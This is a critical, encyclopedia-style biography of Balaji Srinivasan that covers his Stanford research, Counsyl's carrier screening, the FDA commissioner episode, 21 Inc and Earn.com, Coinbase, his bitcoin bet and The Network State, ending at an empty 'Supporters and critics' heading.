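# Balaji Srinivasan: his career from Stanford and Counsyl to Coinbase, The Network State and commentary on AI

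## Stanford, the genetic-testing company Counsyl, and the FDA

Balaji S. Srinivasan (born 1980) is an American-born engineer, company founder, investor and writer. He co-founded the genetic-testing company Counsyl in 2007. In 2013 he co-founded 21 Inc, a bitcoin company that later became Earn.com. Bitcoin is the first and largest cryptocurrency, a form of digital money whose ownership is recorded by a network of computers instead of a bank. He joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner in December 2013. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought Earn.com in April 2018 and made Srinivasan its first chief technology officer, a job he left in 2019. In 2022 he published *The Network State*, a book about online communities that buy land in many places and eventually gain diplomatic recognition. He opened the Network School in Malaysia in September 2024. Malaysian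 authorities closed it in July 2026, and it moved to Kazakhstan.

### Stanford

Srinivasan earned all his degrees at Stanford: a bachelor's in 2000, master's degrees in 2004 and 2005, and a doctorate in 2006, according to The Stanford Daily's *Startup engineering course challenges students with real world problems* (2013). Srinivasan's *About Balaji* lists his BS, MS and PhD in electrical engineering and his other master's in chemical engineering. Although his PhD was in electrical engineering, his doctoral research was in computational biology. Academic Tree, a database of academic advisers and their students, lists Harley McAdams as his adviser and "Protein interaction networks: Integration, analysis, and alignment" as his thesis.

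The thesis title refers to a practical problem of the early 2000s. Biologists had the complete genomes of many bacteria, and so a list of their proteins, but often no idea which proteins worked together. They had several indirect clues, each of them noisy, and the clues often contradicted one another. Srinivasan, Novak and colleagues (2006), in *Integrated Protein Interaction Networks for 11 Microbes*, merged four of these clues into a single probability for every pair of proteins in a microbe:

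- coexpression: whether cells turn the two genes up and down together
- coinheritance: whether species that have one gene tend to have the other
- colocation: whether the genes sit close together on the chromosome
- coevolution: whether the two proteins change in step from species to species

This is binary classification, a standard machine-learning problem in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into two classes. The labels came from public databases of protein function. A pair of proteins counted as linked if they shared a functional category and as unlinked if their categories did not overlap. In the bacterium *Caulobacter crescentus*, this gave about 310,000 labelled pairs, 4.6 percent of them linked, and left about 6.6 million pairs to predict.

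The team then estimated how the evidence E is distributed among linked pairs and among unlinked ones, using kernel density estimation, which turns a scatter of data points into a smooth curve. Bayes' rule converts the two curves into the probability they wanted:

P(linked | E) = P(E | linked) P(linked) / [P(E | linked) P(linked) + P(E | unlinked) P(unlinked)]

Because linked pairs are so rare, a pair passes the 50 percent cut-off for the final networks only if its pattern of evidence is about 21 times as common among linked pairs as among unlinked ones (0.954 divided by 0.046). The fraction is also unstable when its denominator is small, so the team recomputed it on 20 random resamples of the data and averaged the results, a technique called bootstrap aggregation.

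All four clues together scored 0.711 in *Caulobacter*, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This was a modest improvement over the best single clue, which scored 0.653, and a simpler method that treated the clues as independent, which scored 0.675. The team thought its accuracy figures were probably too low, since many "unlinked" labels only meant that nobody had yet found a link.

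A test in living bacteria is more persuasive. Srinivasan also helped develop *Graemlin* (2006), an algorithm that compares protein networks across species to find groups of proteins that evolution has kept together. In *Genetic and Computational Identification of a Conserved Bacterial Metabolic Module*, Boutte, Srinivasan and colleagues (2008) used both tools, by then with networks for 305 genomes. They worked out in the laboratory which genes let *Caulobacter* feed on a sugar called myo-inositol, then used Graemlin to look for the matching genes in five related bacteria. In one of these, *Sinorhizobium meliloti*, Graemlin identified a set of genes as the probable transporter for the sugar. Bacteria with those genes disrupted could no longer grow on myo-inositol alone. This confirmed one prediction, which comparing gene sequences had not been enough to make with confidence.

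Srinivasan taught data mining, statistics and computational biology in Stanford's statistics department, according to his biography on the online-course platform Coursera. His better-known course, Startup Engineering, first ran at Stanford in early 2012 and went online for free in the summer of 2013. He told The Stanford Daily that the idea came from the gap he found between academic and professional work when he left to start Counsyl. Class Central's *Startup Engineering* page lists Vijay Pande as his co-teacher and gives a syllabus that runs from software testing to accounting and regulation. Online students had to build a crowdfunding site that took bitcoin. One reviewer on Class Central found the course a bit overambitious, with too many topics at once.

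### Counsyl

According to Fortune, Srinivasan founded Counsyl with his brother in a Stanford dormitory. The company sold a test for people planning to have children.

People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A recessive disease appears only when both copies have a harmful mutation. Someone with one harmful and one working copy is a carrier, who is healthy and usually has no idea. Each parent passes on one copy at random, so if both parents are carriers for the same gene, the chance that a child gets the harmful copy from both is ½ × ½, or one in four. That holds for each pregnancy afresh. (The child has a one-in-two chance of being a carrier too, and a one-in-four chance of getting two working copies.)

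Such couples are rare for any single disease. If one person in *n* is a carrier and people choose partners at random, one couple in *n*² is at risk and one birth in 4*n*² is affected. About one in 30 Ashkenazi Jews is a carrier of Tay–Sachs, a disease that destroys the nervous system in early childhood, compared with about one in 300 people in the general population. At those rates, the disease would affect one birth in 3,600 among Ashkenazi Jews and one in 360,000 in the general population. Testing for one disease at a time therefore made sense mainly for groups with a known high risk, and Jewish communities had screened for Tay–Sachs since the 1970s with great success.

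In *A universal carrier test for the long tail of Mendelian disease* (2010), Srinivasan, Evans and colleagues wanted to extend that success to everyone. They argued that Mendelian diseases, which are caused by a fault in a single gene, are individually rare but collectively common, so a single cheap test for all of them would be worth giving to the whole population even if a test for any one would not be. Counsyl's test covered more than 100 diseases from one saliva sample.

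In December 2010, Scientific American's *One Hundred Tests* put the price of Counsyl's test at $350, when dozens of separate tests cost several hundred dollars apiece. The price came down because Counsyl's laboratory checked only for particular single-letter changes that earlier research had tied to disease, and checked for all of them in one run. Some of the older tests sequenced a whole gene. If both partners were carriers for the same disease, they could use in vitro fertilisation and choose an embryo without it, or adopt.

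Counsyl claimed that its test was more than 99 percent sensitive and specific, meaning that it rarely missed a mutation or reported one that was not there. For the 2010 paper, the team ran the test on a median of 147 samples with each variant and 525 without it, and reported that it compared favourably with blood tests for single genes. Even if the test detected a variant in all 147 samples, its miss rate for that variant could still be as high as about 2 percent by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of samples), so the 99 percent figure makes more sense for the panel as a whole. Pasquale Patrizio, who directed the Yale Fertility Center, advised Counsyl and co-authored the paper, told Scientific American that the test was a breakthrough for his patients.

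In 2013, Lazarin and colleagues, including Srinivasan, published a larger study of 23,453 people whose doctors had ordered the test. *Changing trends in carrier screening for genetic disease in the United States* describes the panel as checking 417 mutations in 108 disorders. Of those tested, 24 percent were carriers for at least one disorder, and 5.2 percent for more than one. The people tested came from obstetric, genetics and infertility clinics, so they were not a random sample of the population. A carrier is at risk of having an affected child only if the other parent carries the same disease. Even so, *Changing trends* puts the overall risk of an affected child at one in 280, higher than the risk of a neural tube defect, which doctors screen for in every pregnancy.

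The study also bore on whether doctors should choose tests by ethnicity, as professional guidelines then advised for many diseases. MDedge's *Universal carrier screening* reports that 433 carriers would not have learned their status that way. About 26 percent of the carriers of familial dysautonomia, a nerve disease that doctors associate with Ashkenazi Jews, did not report Jewish ancestry. Almost 77 percent of the carrier results were for diseases missing altogether from the guidelines of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. (The 433 presumably counts only diseases that were in the guidelines, or it would be far larger.)

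### Objections to broad screening

The medical objections were mostly about what a negative result means. The panel could find only the mutations on its list, and some geneticists told ABC7 News that it left out many mutations and that others were hard to interpret. For a rare disease in a little-studied population, the known mutations might be a small share of those that exist, so a negative result would lower a person's estimated risk only slightly. A broad panel also detects mild conditions. Some people with mutations for Gaucher disease are never diagnosed, according to MDedge, and a couple may find such a result alarming and not very useful.

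Another objection is that most of the benefit comes from a short list. Guo and colleagues calculated that screening 415 genes would find almost the same number of couples at risk of a severe recessive disease as screening just 40 of them, and *A Data-Driven Approach to Carrier Screening for Common Recessive Diseases* cites this result in proposing a smaller panel. This is a good argument against ever-longer panels and, to some extent, against Counsyl's hundred diseases. It would be stronger if the extra diseases cost much to include, but *Changing trends* notes that a broad panel often costs no more than the ethnicity-based ones. The remaining drawback of a longer panel is the extra counselling and worry.

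Defenders of broad panels reply that the short lists in use were the wrong ones. *Recent advances in prenatal genetic screening and testing* observes that many people do not know their ancestry accurately and that populations are mixing, so a list that depends on ethnicity will miss people. A later study of 346,790 people, summarised by Medical Xpress (2016), used test results to model hypothetical couples. It counted only severe or profound diseases, roughly those that cause intellectual disability or a much shorter life. The researchers estimated that between 95 in 100,000 fetuses (for Hispanic couples) and 392 in 100,000 (for Ashkenazi Jewish couples) would be at risk. In most groups, broad screening picked up more of these than the guideline tests did.

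The profession has since moved much closer to Counsyl's position. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics now proposes a standard list of 113 genes for carrier screening, according to *Carrier frequency estimation of pathogenic variants*. That is about the size of the panel Counsyl was selling in 2010.

Some people also worried about "designer babies," fearing that parents who test for disease today will test for height or intelligence tomorrow. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who was advising Counsyl on ethics, answered in Scientific American that the test reads single genes, while a trait like intelligence depends on a great many. He was right about what the 2010 test could do, but his answer does not address the worry about later tests.

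Counsyl did well commercially. According to Srinivasan's Coursera biography from his teaching days, the company tested more than 2.5 percent of US births and raised over $65 million, some of it from investor Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund. In 2013 *MIT Technology Review* put Srinivasan on its list of innovators under 35 for the work. Myriad Genetics, a larger diagnostics company, agreed to buy Counsyl for $375 million in May 2018, more than four years after he joined Andreessen Horowitz.

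### The FDA post

In the winter of 2016–17, Thiel was advising President-elect Donald Trump, who needed a commissioner for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines Americans can buy. Trump arranged to meet two investors with ties to Thiel, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in KFF Health News' *Trump Eyes Silicon Valley As Recruiting Ground For FDA Chief* (2017). They were Jim O'Neill of the investment firm Mithril Capital and Srinivasan, by then a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Srinivasan met Trump on January 12, and *Silicon Valley Exec Meets Trump for FDA Job* (Keown, 2017) described him as a possible front-runner.

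He had spent years attacking the agency on Twitter. Shortly after the meeting he deleted all his tweets, but other people had saved copies. Endpoints News says in *Libertarian ideas on FDA deregulation threaten biotech* that it was the first to report the deletion. Peter Kafka covered it for the technology site Recode that January, under a headline that said Srinivasan "hates the FDA".

Srinivasan summarized his case in one of the deleted tweets: "For every thalidomide, many dead from slowed approvals." Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. A regulator can make the mistake of approving a harmful drug, or of holding back a drug that would have saved people while it waits for more evidence. The victims of a harmful drug are easy to see, but people who die waiting for a good one look like people who died of their disease, so a regulator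 who fears blame will worry too little about them. This is a serious argument, and economists had made it long before Srinivasan did. However, he gave no count to support his claim of "many" deaths.

Srinivasan's alternative was more radical than that of O'Neill, who wanted the FDA to approve any drug shown to be safe and let patients find out whether it worked. *The FDA Should Only Approve Drugs Backed By Science* (2017), a critical piece on the science blog The Finch and Pea, says Srinivasan suggested that patients could rate drugs much as they rate Uber drivers. It objects that people believe all sorts of things about what makes them healthier. A passenger can tell whether a driver got to the airport on time, but a patient who feels better after two weeks on a pill cannot know whether the pill helped, since many illnesses pass by themselves and expecting to improve can make people feel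 improved. Trials compare treated patients with similar untreated ones for this reason, and even a large number of ratings does not provide that comparison.

*How Donald Trump's FDA Could Be Bad for Your Health*, in Pacific Standard, made a related argument against approving drugs on safety alone. No drug is completely safe, so the FDA has to judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which it can't do without knowing the benefits. The article's example was thalidomide, which the agency approved in 2006 as a cancer treatment. Side effects that are intolerable in a sedative may be acceptable in a drug that holds back a cancer. Thalidomide is also an awkward example for Srinivasan because the United States escaped most of the harm after an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application by repeatedly asking for more data.

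Robert Califf, the outgoing commissioner, also defended the existing rules. He believed the public still wanted proof that a drug worked, Black (2017) reported in *Silicon Valley Figures May Play Role in New FDA*. Some critics thought the bar was already too low. Science-Based Medicine, a blog that argues for stricter evidence in medicine, pointed to a commentary in *Nature* in which two bioethicists made that argument about preclinical research, the laboratory and animal work that comes before trials in people.

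None of this fully answers the point about delay, because trials take years and some patients die in the meantime. But without trials nobody could tell which of the delayed drugs would have saved them, so the critics had the stronger argument about ratings, even if the FDA was too slow.

Gizmodo also pointed out that neither Srinivasan nor O'Neill had a significant medical background, so appointing either would have broken with 50 years of practice at the agency. Endpoints News soon heard that Srinivasan might no longer be in line for the job. Trump chose Scott Gottlieb, a physician and former FDA deputy commissioner who also wanted quicker approvals, and the Senate confirmed him in May 2017.

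## Andreessen Horowitz, 21 Inc and Coinbase

On December 9, 2013, Andreessen Horowitz announced that Srinivasan would join as a general partner, a senior member who helps choose and oversee the venture capital firm's investments. The firm listed his interests as healthcare, education, bitcoin, drones and 3D printing, according to VCPost's *Geneticist Srinivasan to join venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2013). In *21*, Srinivasan (2015) wrote that he had been talking to the firm's partners about bitcoin since May 2013, and that they agreed he should work there on bitcoin, biomedicine, online courses and "regulated industries more broadly", one of which he already knew from Counsyl.

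His early investments at Andreessen Horowitz included OpenGov, which sells software to governments, and Omada Health, which ran an online programme for people at risk of diabetes and went public in 2025. He also backed Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories and later reached a valuation of about $6 billion. In April 2014 he co-founded Teleport, a search engine for people choosing where to live and work. The relocation company Topia bought it in 2017. He also co-founded Coin Center in 2014, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on cryptocurrency policy.

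All this time he had a company of his own, in which Andreessen Horowitz was a major investor. In May 2013 he and four others, among them his friend Matthew Pauker, had started a bitcoin business called 21e6, later 21 Inc. (In scientific notation, 21e6 is 21 million, the most bitcoins that can ever exist.) Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round in it with $25 million, and Business Insider's *A stealth startup called 21 has raised $116 million* says he joined the firm after that. His titles changed several times over the next few years:

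| Date | At Andreessen Horowitz | At his own company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2013 | none | co-founder |
| December 2013 | general partner | co-founder, later chairman |
| March 2015 | part-time board partner | full-time |
| May 2015 | board partner | chief executive; Pauker becomes chairman |
| April 2018 | board partner | sells the company, joins Coinbase |

### Bitcoin mining

Thousands of computers keep copies of bitcoin's blockchain, the shared record of every transaction. Some of them compete to add the next block of transactions, which is called mining. To win, a computer has to find a number that, when combined with the block and run through a fixed scrambling formula, gives a result below a certain target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a computer's chance of winning is its share of all the guesses on the network. In May 2015 each winner got 25 new bitcoins, worth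 $5,950 according to Stratechery's *21 Inc. and the Future of Bitcoin*.

The network adjusts the target so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. That makes 144 blocks and 3,600 new bitcoins a day, worth about $860,000 at the time. A new machine takes a share of this total from the others without increasing it. Miners therefore compete by lowering their cost per guess, using custom-built chips and the cheapest electricity they can find.

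For its first two years 21 was an ordinary mining company. It designed its own chips, had Intel make them and ran them in data centres. According to a late 2014 company overview leaked to the trade publication CoinDesk, 21 mined 5,700 bitcoins in 2013 and 69,000 in 2014. The 2014 figure would be about 5 percent of all the bitcoins mined that year. In CoinDesk's *Inside 21's Plans to Bring Bitcoin to the Masses*, a spokesperson for 21 said that much of the overview was inaccurate and the rest obsolete.

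Swanson's *Blockchain 2040* (2018), a hostile but detailed history, lists three funding rounds for 21 Inc: $5 million in May 2013, about $65 million that December ($30 million of it debt) and $56 million in a round announced in March 2015. These add up to about $126 million, close to the $125 million that the journalist Nathaniel Popper reported, but the company gave its total as $116 million. Either total was a record for a bitcoin startup, as Coinbase had raised $106.7 million by then, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Startup 21 Announces $116 Million All-Star Backing*.

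Popper, in passages that Swanson quotes, wrote that 21 appealed to venture capital firms partly because they generally felt they couldn't buy bitcoins directly, but could buy a share in a company that paid its dividends in bitcoin. He also wrote that the company had paid back all its investors by March 2015. By then, though, the business was in trouble. Bitcoin's price had fallen about 80 percent from its 2013 peak, and competitors in China and Georgia could mine more cheaply. 21 had also signed leases with data centres where electricity was so expensive that mining bitcoins was no cheaper than buying them.

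### Mining chips in everyday devices

In May 2015 Srinivasan, the newly appointed chief executive, announced a different plan, in which 21 would sell a small mining chip, the BitShare, for manufacturers to build into their products. The leaked overview had suggested phone chargers, routers, PCs and game consoles, with the device's owner keeping 25 percent of what the chip mined and 21 taking 75 percent.

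The chip was meant to get a little bitcoin to people who would never open an account at an exchange. They could then spend it in amounts too small for a credit card, for example to read one article or skip the advertisements in a video. CoinDesk's *21 Inc Confirms Plans for Mass Bitcoin Miner Distribution* (2015) reported that Srinivasan thought the most important use in the long run might be making phones cheaper in developing countries. The manufacturer would sell the phone at a discount and recover the money from the chip.

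The chip would have earned its owner very little. According to the overview, a chip working alone would need 34,722 days, or about 95 years, to win a block. 21 therefore planned to pool the chips with its data centres and share the winnings, which CoinDesk says would pay users about 17 cents a day. But pooling makes income steadier without raising the average. The 25-bitcoin reward for a block, spread over 34,722 days, is 0.00072 bitcoins a day, which was worth 17 cents, so CoinDesk's figure looks like the chip's entire output before 21 took its share. The owner's quarter would be about 4 cents a day, or $16 a year, and the owner would pay for all the electricity. Stratechery concluded that consumers would do far better to buy bitcoin from industrial miners.

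Selling more devices would have made this worse. If 21 had put chips in 100 million devices and driven every other miner out of business, the whole $860,000 a day would have come to less than a cent per device, and the owner's share to about 80 cents a year. A higher bitcoin price would have helped for a while, but it would also have attracted professional miners with newer chips, and owners would not have upgraded the chips in their phone chargers to keep up.

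Stratechery still saw some merit in the plan. Households leave their routers on all day because they value the convenience more than the electricity, and they might feel the same about a chip that let their devices make payments and prove their identity. If the applications were good enough, the mining income might not matter much. But those applications didn't exist yet, and a manufacturer who believed in them could have loaded each device with a few cents of bitcoin and left out the mining chip.

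21 did talk to large companies. The overview included an email in which Intel's chief executive said he would have a colleague evaluate the idea. Comcast confirmed it had held "exploratory" talks with 21 but said it had no plans to work with the company. Other companies also tried to sell embedded mining chips, but Swanson wrote in 2018 that none had succeeded.

### The 21 Bitcoin Computer

21 sold the chip to the public inside a $399.99 computer, which went on sale through Amazon in September 2015 and shipped that November. The computer combined a Raspberry Pi (a cheap, basic computer popular with hobbyists), 21's mining chip, and a memory card with a copy of the blockchain, according to The Register's *For just $400 you can have this Raspberry Pi* (2015). Hobbyists estimated that the parts cost about $247. Amazon took 25 percent of the sale price, which would have left 21 around $50 a unit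 after parts to cover everything else.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, calculated that a buyer would earn 10.5 cents a day after electricity costs, or $38 a year, so the machine would take more than ten years to pay for itself. Bitcoin's mining reward halves about every four years, and the next halving was due in 2016. Buterin estimated that this would cut the profit to 3 cents a day, because the electricity would cost as much as before. At that rate, the machine would take 36 years to pay for itself, even if no new miners joined the network.

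21 marketed the machine more to programmers than to miners. Programmers could use it to charge for small online services, such as translating a piece of text (Engadget, 2015), and their programs could spend the small amount of bitcoin it mined from the first day. That was reasonable to want, but Buterin's alternative, loading a Raspberry Pi with $200 of cryptocurrency, would give the programs much more to spend.

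21 Inc never disclosed sales figures. In April 2016 it opened an online marketplace for these paid services with 50 apps, all built by its own staff. The number reached 95 in early July and fell to 76 six weeks later. Swanson blames a lack of users for the drop.

### Earn.com and "The Turnaround"

One of the tutorials that came with the computer showed how to charge people for sending you email. Paid email turned out to be the most promising thing 21 had made. In October 2017 the company ended support for the computer and the marketplace, renamed itself Earn.com and focused on paid messages.

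A user set up a public profile with a price for replying to strangers. The sender paid in bitcoin, and only if the user replied. Users could also join lists of people with a particular skill and earn money from small tasks such as surveys. According to company figures in CoinDesk's *Meet Earn.com*, over 30 percent of recipients replied within 24 hours to an offer of $1 and over 70 percent to an offer of $10, compared with a few percent for ordinary unsolicited email.

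Earn.com also planned its own token, with 54 percent of the supply for users and 30 percent for employees and backers. In January 2018 it began giving its users free samples of other companies' new tokens, which Swanson thought risked promoting unregistered securities. One person who read a draft of his article viewed the paid messages more favorably and expected people to use them, but thought they should be a setting in an email program rather than a separate company.

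When Coinbase bought Earn.com in April 2018, Srinivasan published his version of the company's history on Medium under the title "The Turnaround". Finovate's *Coinbase Acquires Earn.com; Adds Balaji Srinivasan as First CTO* quotes his description of the company in that post as "fast-growing" and "cash-flow positive" with a "multimillion dollar revenue run rate". He also wrote that he had not run the company day to day in its early years. Swanson read the post as an attempt to blame the previous management for everything that went wrong.

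Decent evidence supports Srinivasan on the early years. He had already written in his March 2015 post, before there was much failure to explain, that the company had not needed him day to day. An investor in 21 told Popper the same. However, Swanson says that he met Srinivasan in January 2015 and that Srinivasan looked through the leaked slides and dismissed them as an old version, which suggests that he was at least involved in raising money. Even so, the expensive data centres were probably not mainly his doing. But as chief executive he announced the embedded chip and sold the Bitcoin Computer, which both failed too.

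He also claimed that shareholders had received more in cash, cryptocurrency and equity than they had put in. This may well be true, but it depends on which bitcoin price he used, because 21 had paid dividends in bitcoin, which was worth many times more in April 2018 than in early 2015. Returning more than shareholders had invested would also be a modest achievement compared with buying bitcoin. At the May 2015 price, the $56 million from the last round would have bought about 235,000 bitcoins, worth nearly $2 billion by the time of the sale (although buying that many would have pushed the price up).

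### Coinbase

Coinbase announced the purchase of Earn.com on April 16, 2018, without disclosing the terms. Recode put the price at slightly more than $100 million and reported that some of Earn.com's investors had at first balked at the offer. Other reports gave $120 million or more. *Coinbase Just Bought One of Bitcoin's Best-Funded Startups* seems to be the origin of that figure. It reports that a source told CoinDesk, before the deal closed, that the total could exceed $120 million in cash, cryptocurrency, stock and earn-out. The seller gets an earn-out only if the business later meets certain goals, so the two figures may describe the same deal with and without it. Both are far below the $310 million at which investors had valued the company in 2015.

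Andreessen Horowitz owned stakes in both Earn.com and Coinbase, and Swanson thought the firm had merged a struggling investment into a healthy one and called the result a success. Srinivasan also had ties to both companies. Hackett's *Coinbase Buys Bitcoin Startup Earn.com, Hires CEO as Chief Technology Officer* (2018) reported that he and his brother were among Coinbase's earliest backers. These ties make the sale weaker evidence of Earn.com's worth than a sale to an unconnected buyer would have been, though they don't mean the price was unfair. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase acquires paid inbox startup Earn.com for $100M+* (2018) suggested that Coinbase mostly wanted Srinivasan.

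Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, wanted Srinivasan to promote cryptocurrency and recruit engineers as part of his job as chief technology officer. Srinivasan also worked on adding currencies to the exchange, which until then had offered only a handful. By his own account in *About Balaji*, he led the launch of USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar.

Srinivasan announced in May 2019 that he was leaving Coinbase after about a year. A source told The Block that he had wanted more independence and had disagreed with the company about its future products (*Coinbase CTO Balaji Srinivasan is leaving the cryptocurrency exchange*). Coinbase thanked him and said his work had had a major impact.

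By then Earn.com had become Coinbase Earn, which paid users small amounts of a cryptocurrency for learning about it. When he left, Srinivasan said it had closed about $200 million in deals. Its revenue rose from $7.7 million in 2020 to $63.1 million in 2021, according to Coinbase's filings. Some of that growth came from the cryptocurrency boom. Coinbase's *Shareholder Letter Fourth Quarter and Full-Year 2021* (2022) shows that the number of people who used Coinbase in an average month rose from 1.9 million to 8.4 million over the same period. But Earn's revenue per monthly Coinbase user also rose, from about $4 to $7.50. Coinbase Earn brought in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue in 2021, but that is a respectable result for a purchase of roughly $100 million. By then the product was quite different from the paid email service Coinbase had bought, and even further from 21 Inc's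 mining chips.

### Two forecasts

After Coinbase, Srinivasan worked mostly as an independent investor and writer, and two of his predictions got a lot of attention. In January 2020 he warned on Twitter that the new coronavirus in China could become a pandemic, and he criticized San Francisco for planning to go ahead with a Chinese New Year parade. The World Health Organization did not call COVID-19 a pandemic until March 11. The New York Times later said that his early tweets had influenced others to prepare. He relied on public evidence, such as China's lockdown of Wuhan, that most Americans did not take seriously at the time.

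On March 17, 2023, a week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, James Medlock, who writes about economics on Twitter, offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Srinivasan accepted and made his second prediction, betting that one bitcoin would be worth $1 million within 90 days.

Bitcoin was then under $30,000, so it had to rise more than 33-fold. That is about 4 percent a day for 90 days, or a doubling every 18 days. After that rise, all existing bitcoins would have been worth about $19 trillion.

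Srinivasan conceded before the 90 days were up. He settled the bet and gave another $500,000 to the developers who maintain bitcoin's core software. On the original end date, bitcoin was about 3 percent below its price on the day of the bet, and US inflation had fallen.

He later said he had meant the bet as a warning about the fragility of the banking system. Soon after the bet was made, Brandon Kochkodin of Forbes had written that Srinivasan owned a considerable amount of bitcoin and that the bet might be a marketing ploy or even a "pump-and-dump", in which someone talks up an asset to sell it at a higher price. The bet by itself doesn't show that he sold anything. But if such publicity raised the price of bitcoin by about 5 percent, someone with 1,000 bitcoins would recover $1.5 million.

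The bet is hard to read as a sincere forecast. With $1 million he could have bought at least 33 bitcoins, which would have been worth more than $33 million if he was right, and he would still have owned them if he was wrong.

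## The Network State and the Network School

In October 2013, two months before he joined Andreessen Horowitz, Srinivasan gave a talk called "Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit" at Startup School, an event run by the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He called the United States the "Microsoft of nations", a big, aging institution that nobody could fix from inside.

He took his framework from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two responses to a company or country in decline. People can use voice, which means trying to change it from within, or exit, which means leaving it for something else. Loyalty makes them slower to leave. *Silicon Valley’s Ultimate Exit Lyrics*, a transcript of the talk, includes these examples:

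| Setting | Voice | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source software | submit a fix | start a separate version (a "fork") |
| Shop | fill in a complaint form | buy elsewhere |
| Company | propose a turnaround plan | leave to found a startup |
| Country | vote | emigrate |

Srinivasan said Google's founders had to start their own company because they could never have joined Microsoft as employees 26,000 and 26,001 and persuaded it to offer free lunches. His father grew up on a dirt floor in India and left because his vote could not have fixed the economy in his lifetime.

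Srinivasan wanted the technology industry to "build an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology". He expected a backlash from what he called the Paper Belt: Boston's universities, New York's media and banks, Hollywood, and Washington's regulators. He thought arguing back would not be enough, and that the best reply was a working example that left everyone else alone. Exit could also be partial, such as reading Reddit instead of watching television. Some of the forecasts in the talk look poor now, including his prediction that 3D printing would make it impossible to ban physical objects.

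Hirschman was more ambivalent about exit. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would also have complained most effectively, so easy exit can make a failing institution worse. Srinivasan argued that exit "amplifies voice", because those who stay can copy whatever works elsewhere, such as Singapore's health system. Both effects occur, but exit probably leads to improvement more reliably in companies than in large countries. A company loses revenue as soon as customers leave, while the loss of a few thousand engineers may have little effect on a large country.

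Libertarians liked the talk. Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control* stressed that his kind of exit would let people who like the old system keep it. The Seasteading Institute's *Balaji Srinivasan on Silicon Valley’s Ultimate Exit* welcomed him as a supporter of its plan to found communities at sea. The Yale law professor Stephen Carter found the talk "provocative, well-conceived and, in some ways, attractive." The writer Anand Giridharadas described it as a "secession call", a phrase India Currents repeated in its commentary.

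TechCrunch mentioned the talk in an article on links between technology leaders and the Dark Enlightenment, a far-right movement that rejects democracy and whose best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Srinivasan emailed Yarvin after the article appeared. He wrote that if things got hot, it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter". The audience would publish the reporter's private information and send hostile material to the reporter's advertisers, friends and contacts. This proposal is hard to reconcile with a philosophy of leaving one's opponents alone.

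### From online community to state

Srinivasan first used the phrase "network state" in 2015, in a conversation with Toomas Hendrik Ilves, then president of Estonia. Estonia had begun to offer foreigners a digital identity, which Srinivasan saw as a precedent. In *Summary*, a short version of the idea that he first published in 2021, he described the sequence as "cloud first, land last — but not land never". His one-sentence definition there included a leader, a purpose, a cryptocurrency and a plan to crowdfund territory, but not recognition by other governments, which became the final step in the 2022 book.

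The book's fullest definition is in The Network State's *On Network States*, a chapter of the online edition. Srinivasan writes that nobody can found a network state directly, just as nobody can found a public company directly. It has to grow through four stages:

1. A startup society is an online community with a founder and a shared principle.
2. A network union is a startup society whose members can act together.
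3. A network archipelago is a union that has crowdfunded homes, offices and shops in many places and connected them through the internet.
4. A network state is an archipelago that at least one existing government recognizes.

The shared principle is what he calls a moral innovation: something the members think is good and the rest of the world thinks is bad, or the reverse. It can be as small as "sugar bad" or as large as a traditional religion. He puts it first because he thinks communities with a mission outlast those that people join for money, and he cites the historian Paul Johnson's observation that America's religious colonies survived winters that ended the commercial ones. Members apply to join, and money alone should not get them in. (In his later writing, each community would also have its own AI.)

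Members consent to be governed by signing a "social smart contract", a blockchain program that carries out an agreement automatically. It would give the society's administrators limited power over a member's digital accounts and deposits. In Srinivasan's example of law enforcement, the society freezes an offender's deposit after a digital trial, and the smart locks on its buildings stop opening for them. He leaves physical crime to the surrounding country "for a long time", possibly until the society gains diplomatic recognition.

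To earn recognition, the society has to prove its size with a census on a blockchain. Srinivasan gives the example of a society with 10,000 residents, a billion dollars of annual income and ten million square meters of real estate. This community would be rich as well as committed, with an average of $100,000 in annual income and 1,000 square meters of real estate per resident.

Diplomatic recognition is the weakest step in Srinivasan's plan. He compares it to a listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange, but Nasdaq publishes its requirements and earns fees from the companies it lists. Governments publish no such requirements, and a government that recognized a community on its own soil might have to give up some authority there. Recognition by one country also would not bind any other country where the community owned buildings. In *Functional local & network sovereignties*, Hillis, a member of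 Cabin, a community project within the movement, observes that most of the movement's plans, including Srinivasan's, still depend on territory and diplomatic recognition, and he wants to move beyond both.

Srinivasan promoted the idea through the Network State Podcast and, from 2023, an annual conference. In December 2023 he launched the Balaji Fund, a venture fund whose investors include Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and Naval Ravikant, a co-founder of the startup platform AngelList. He renounced his US citizenship in 2023, according to the government's published list, and is now a citizen of Singapore. By 2025 the Financial Times had counted about 120 startup societies.

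The 2025 conference in Singapore advertised more than 8,000 attendees, according to *No Country for Tech Bros* (Venis, 2026). By then, part of the movement had begun trying to influence government policy. Venis describes insiders flying to Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in Florida and drafting proposals for "Freedom Cities", special economic zones on federal land. In 2013, Srinivasan had recommended exit partly because it would not require lobbying.

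### Supporters and critics

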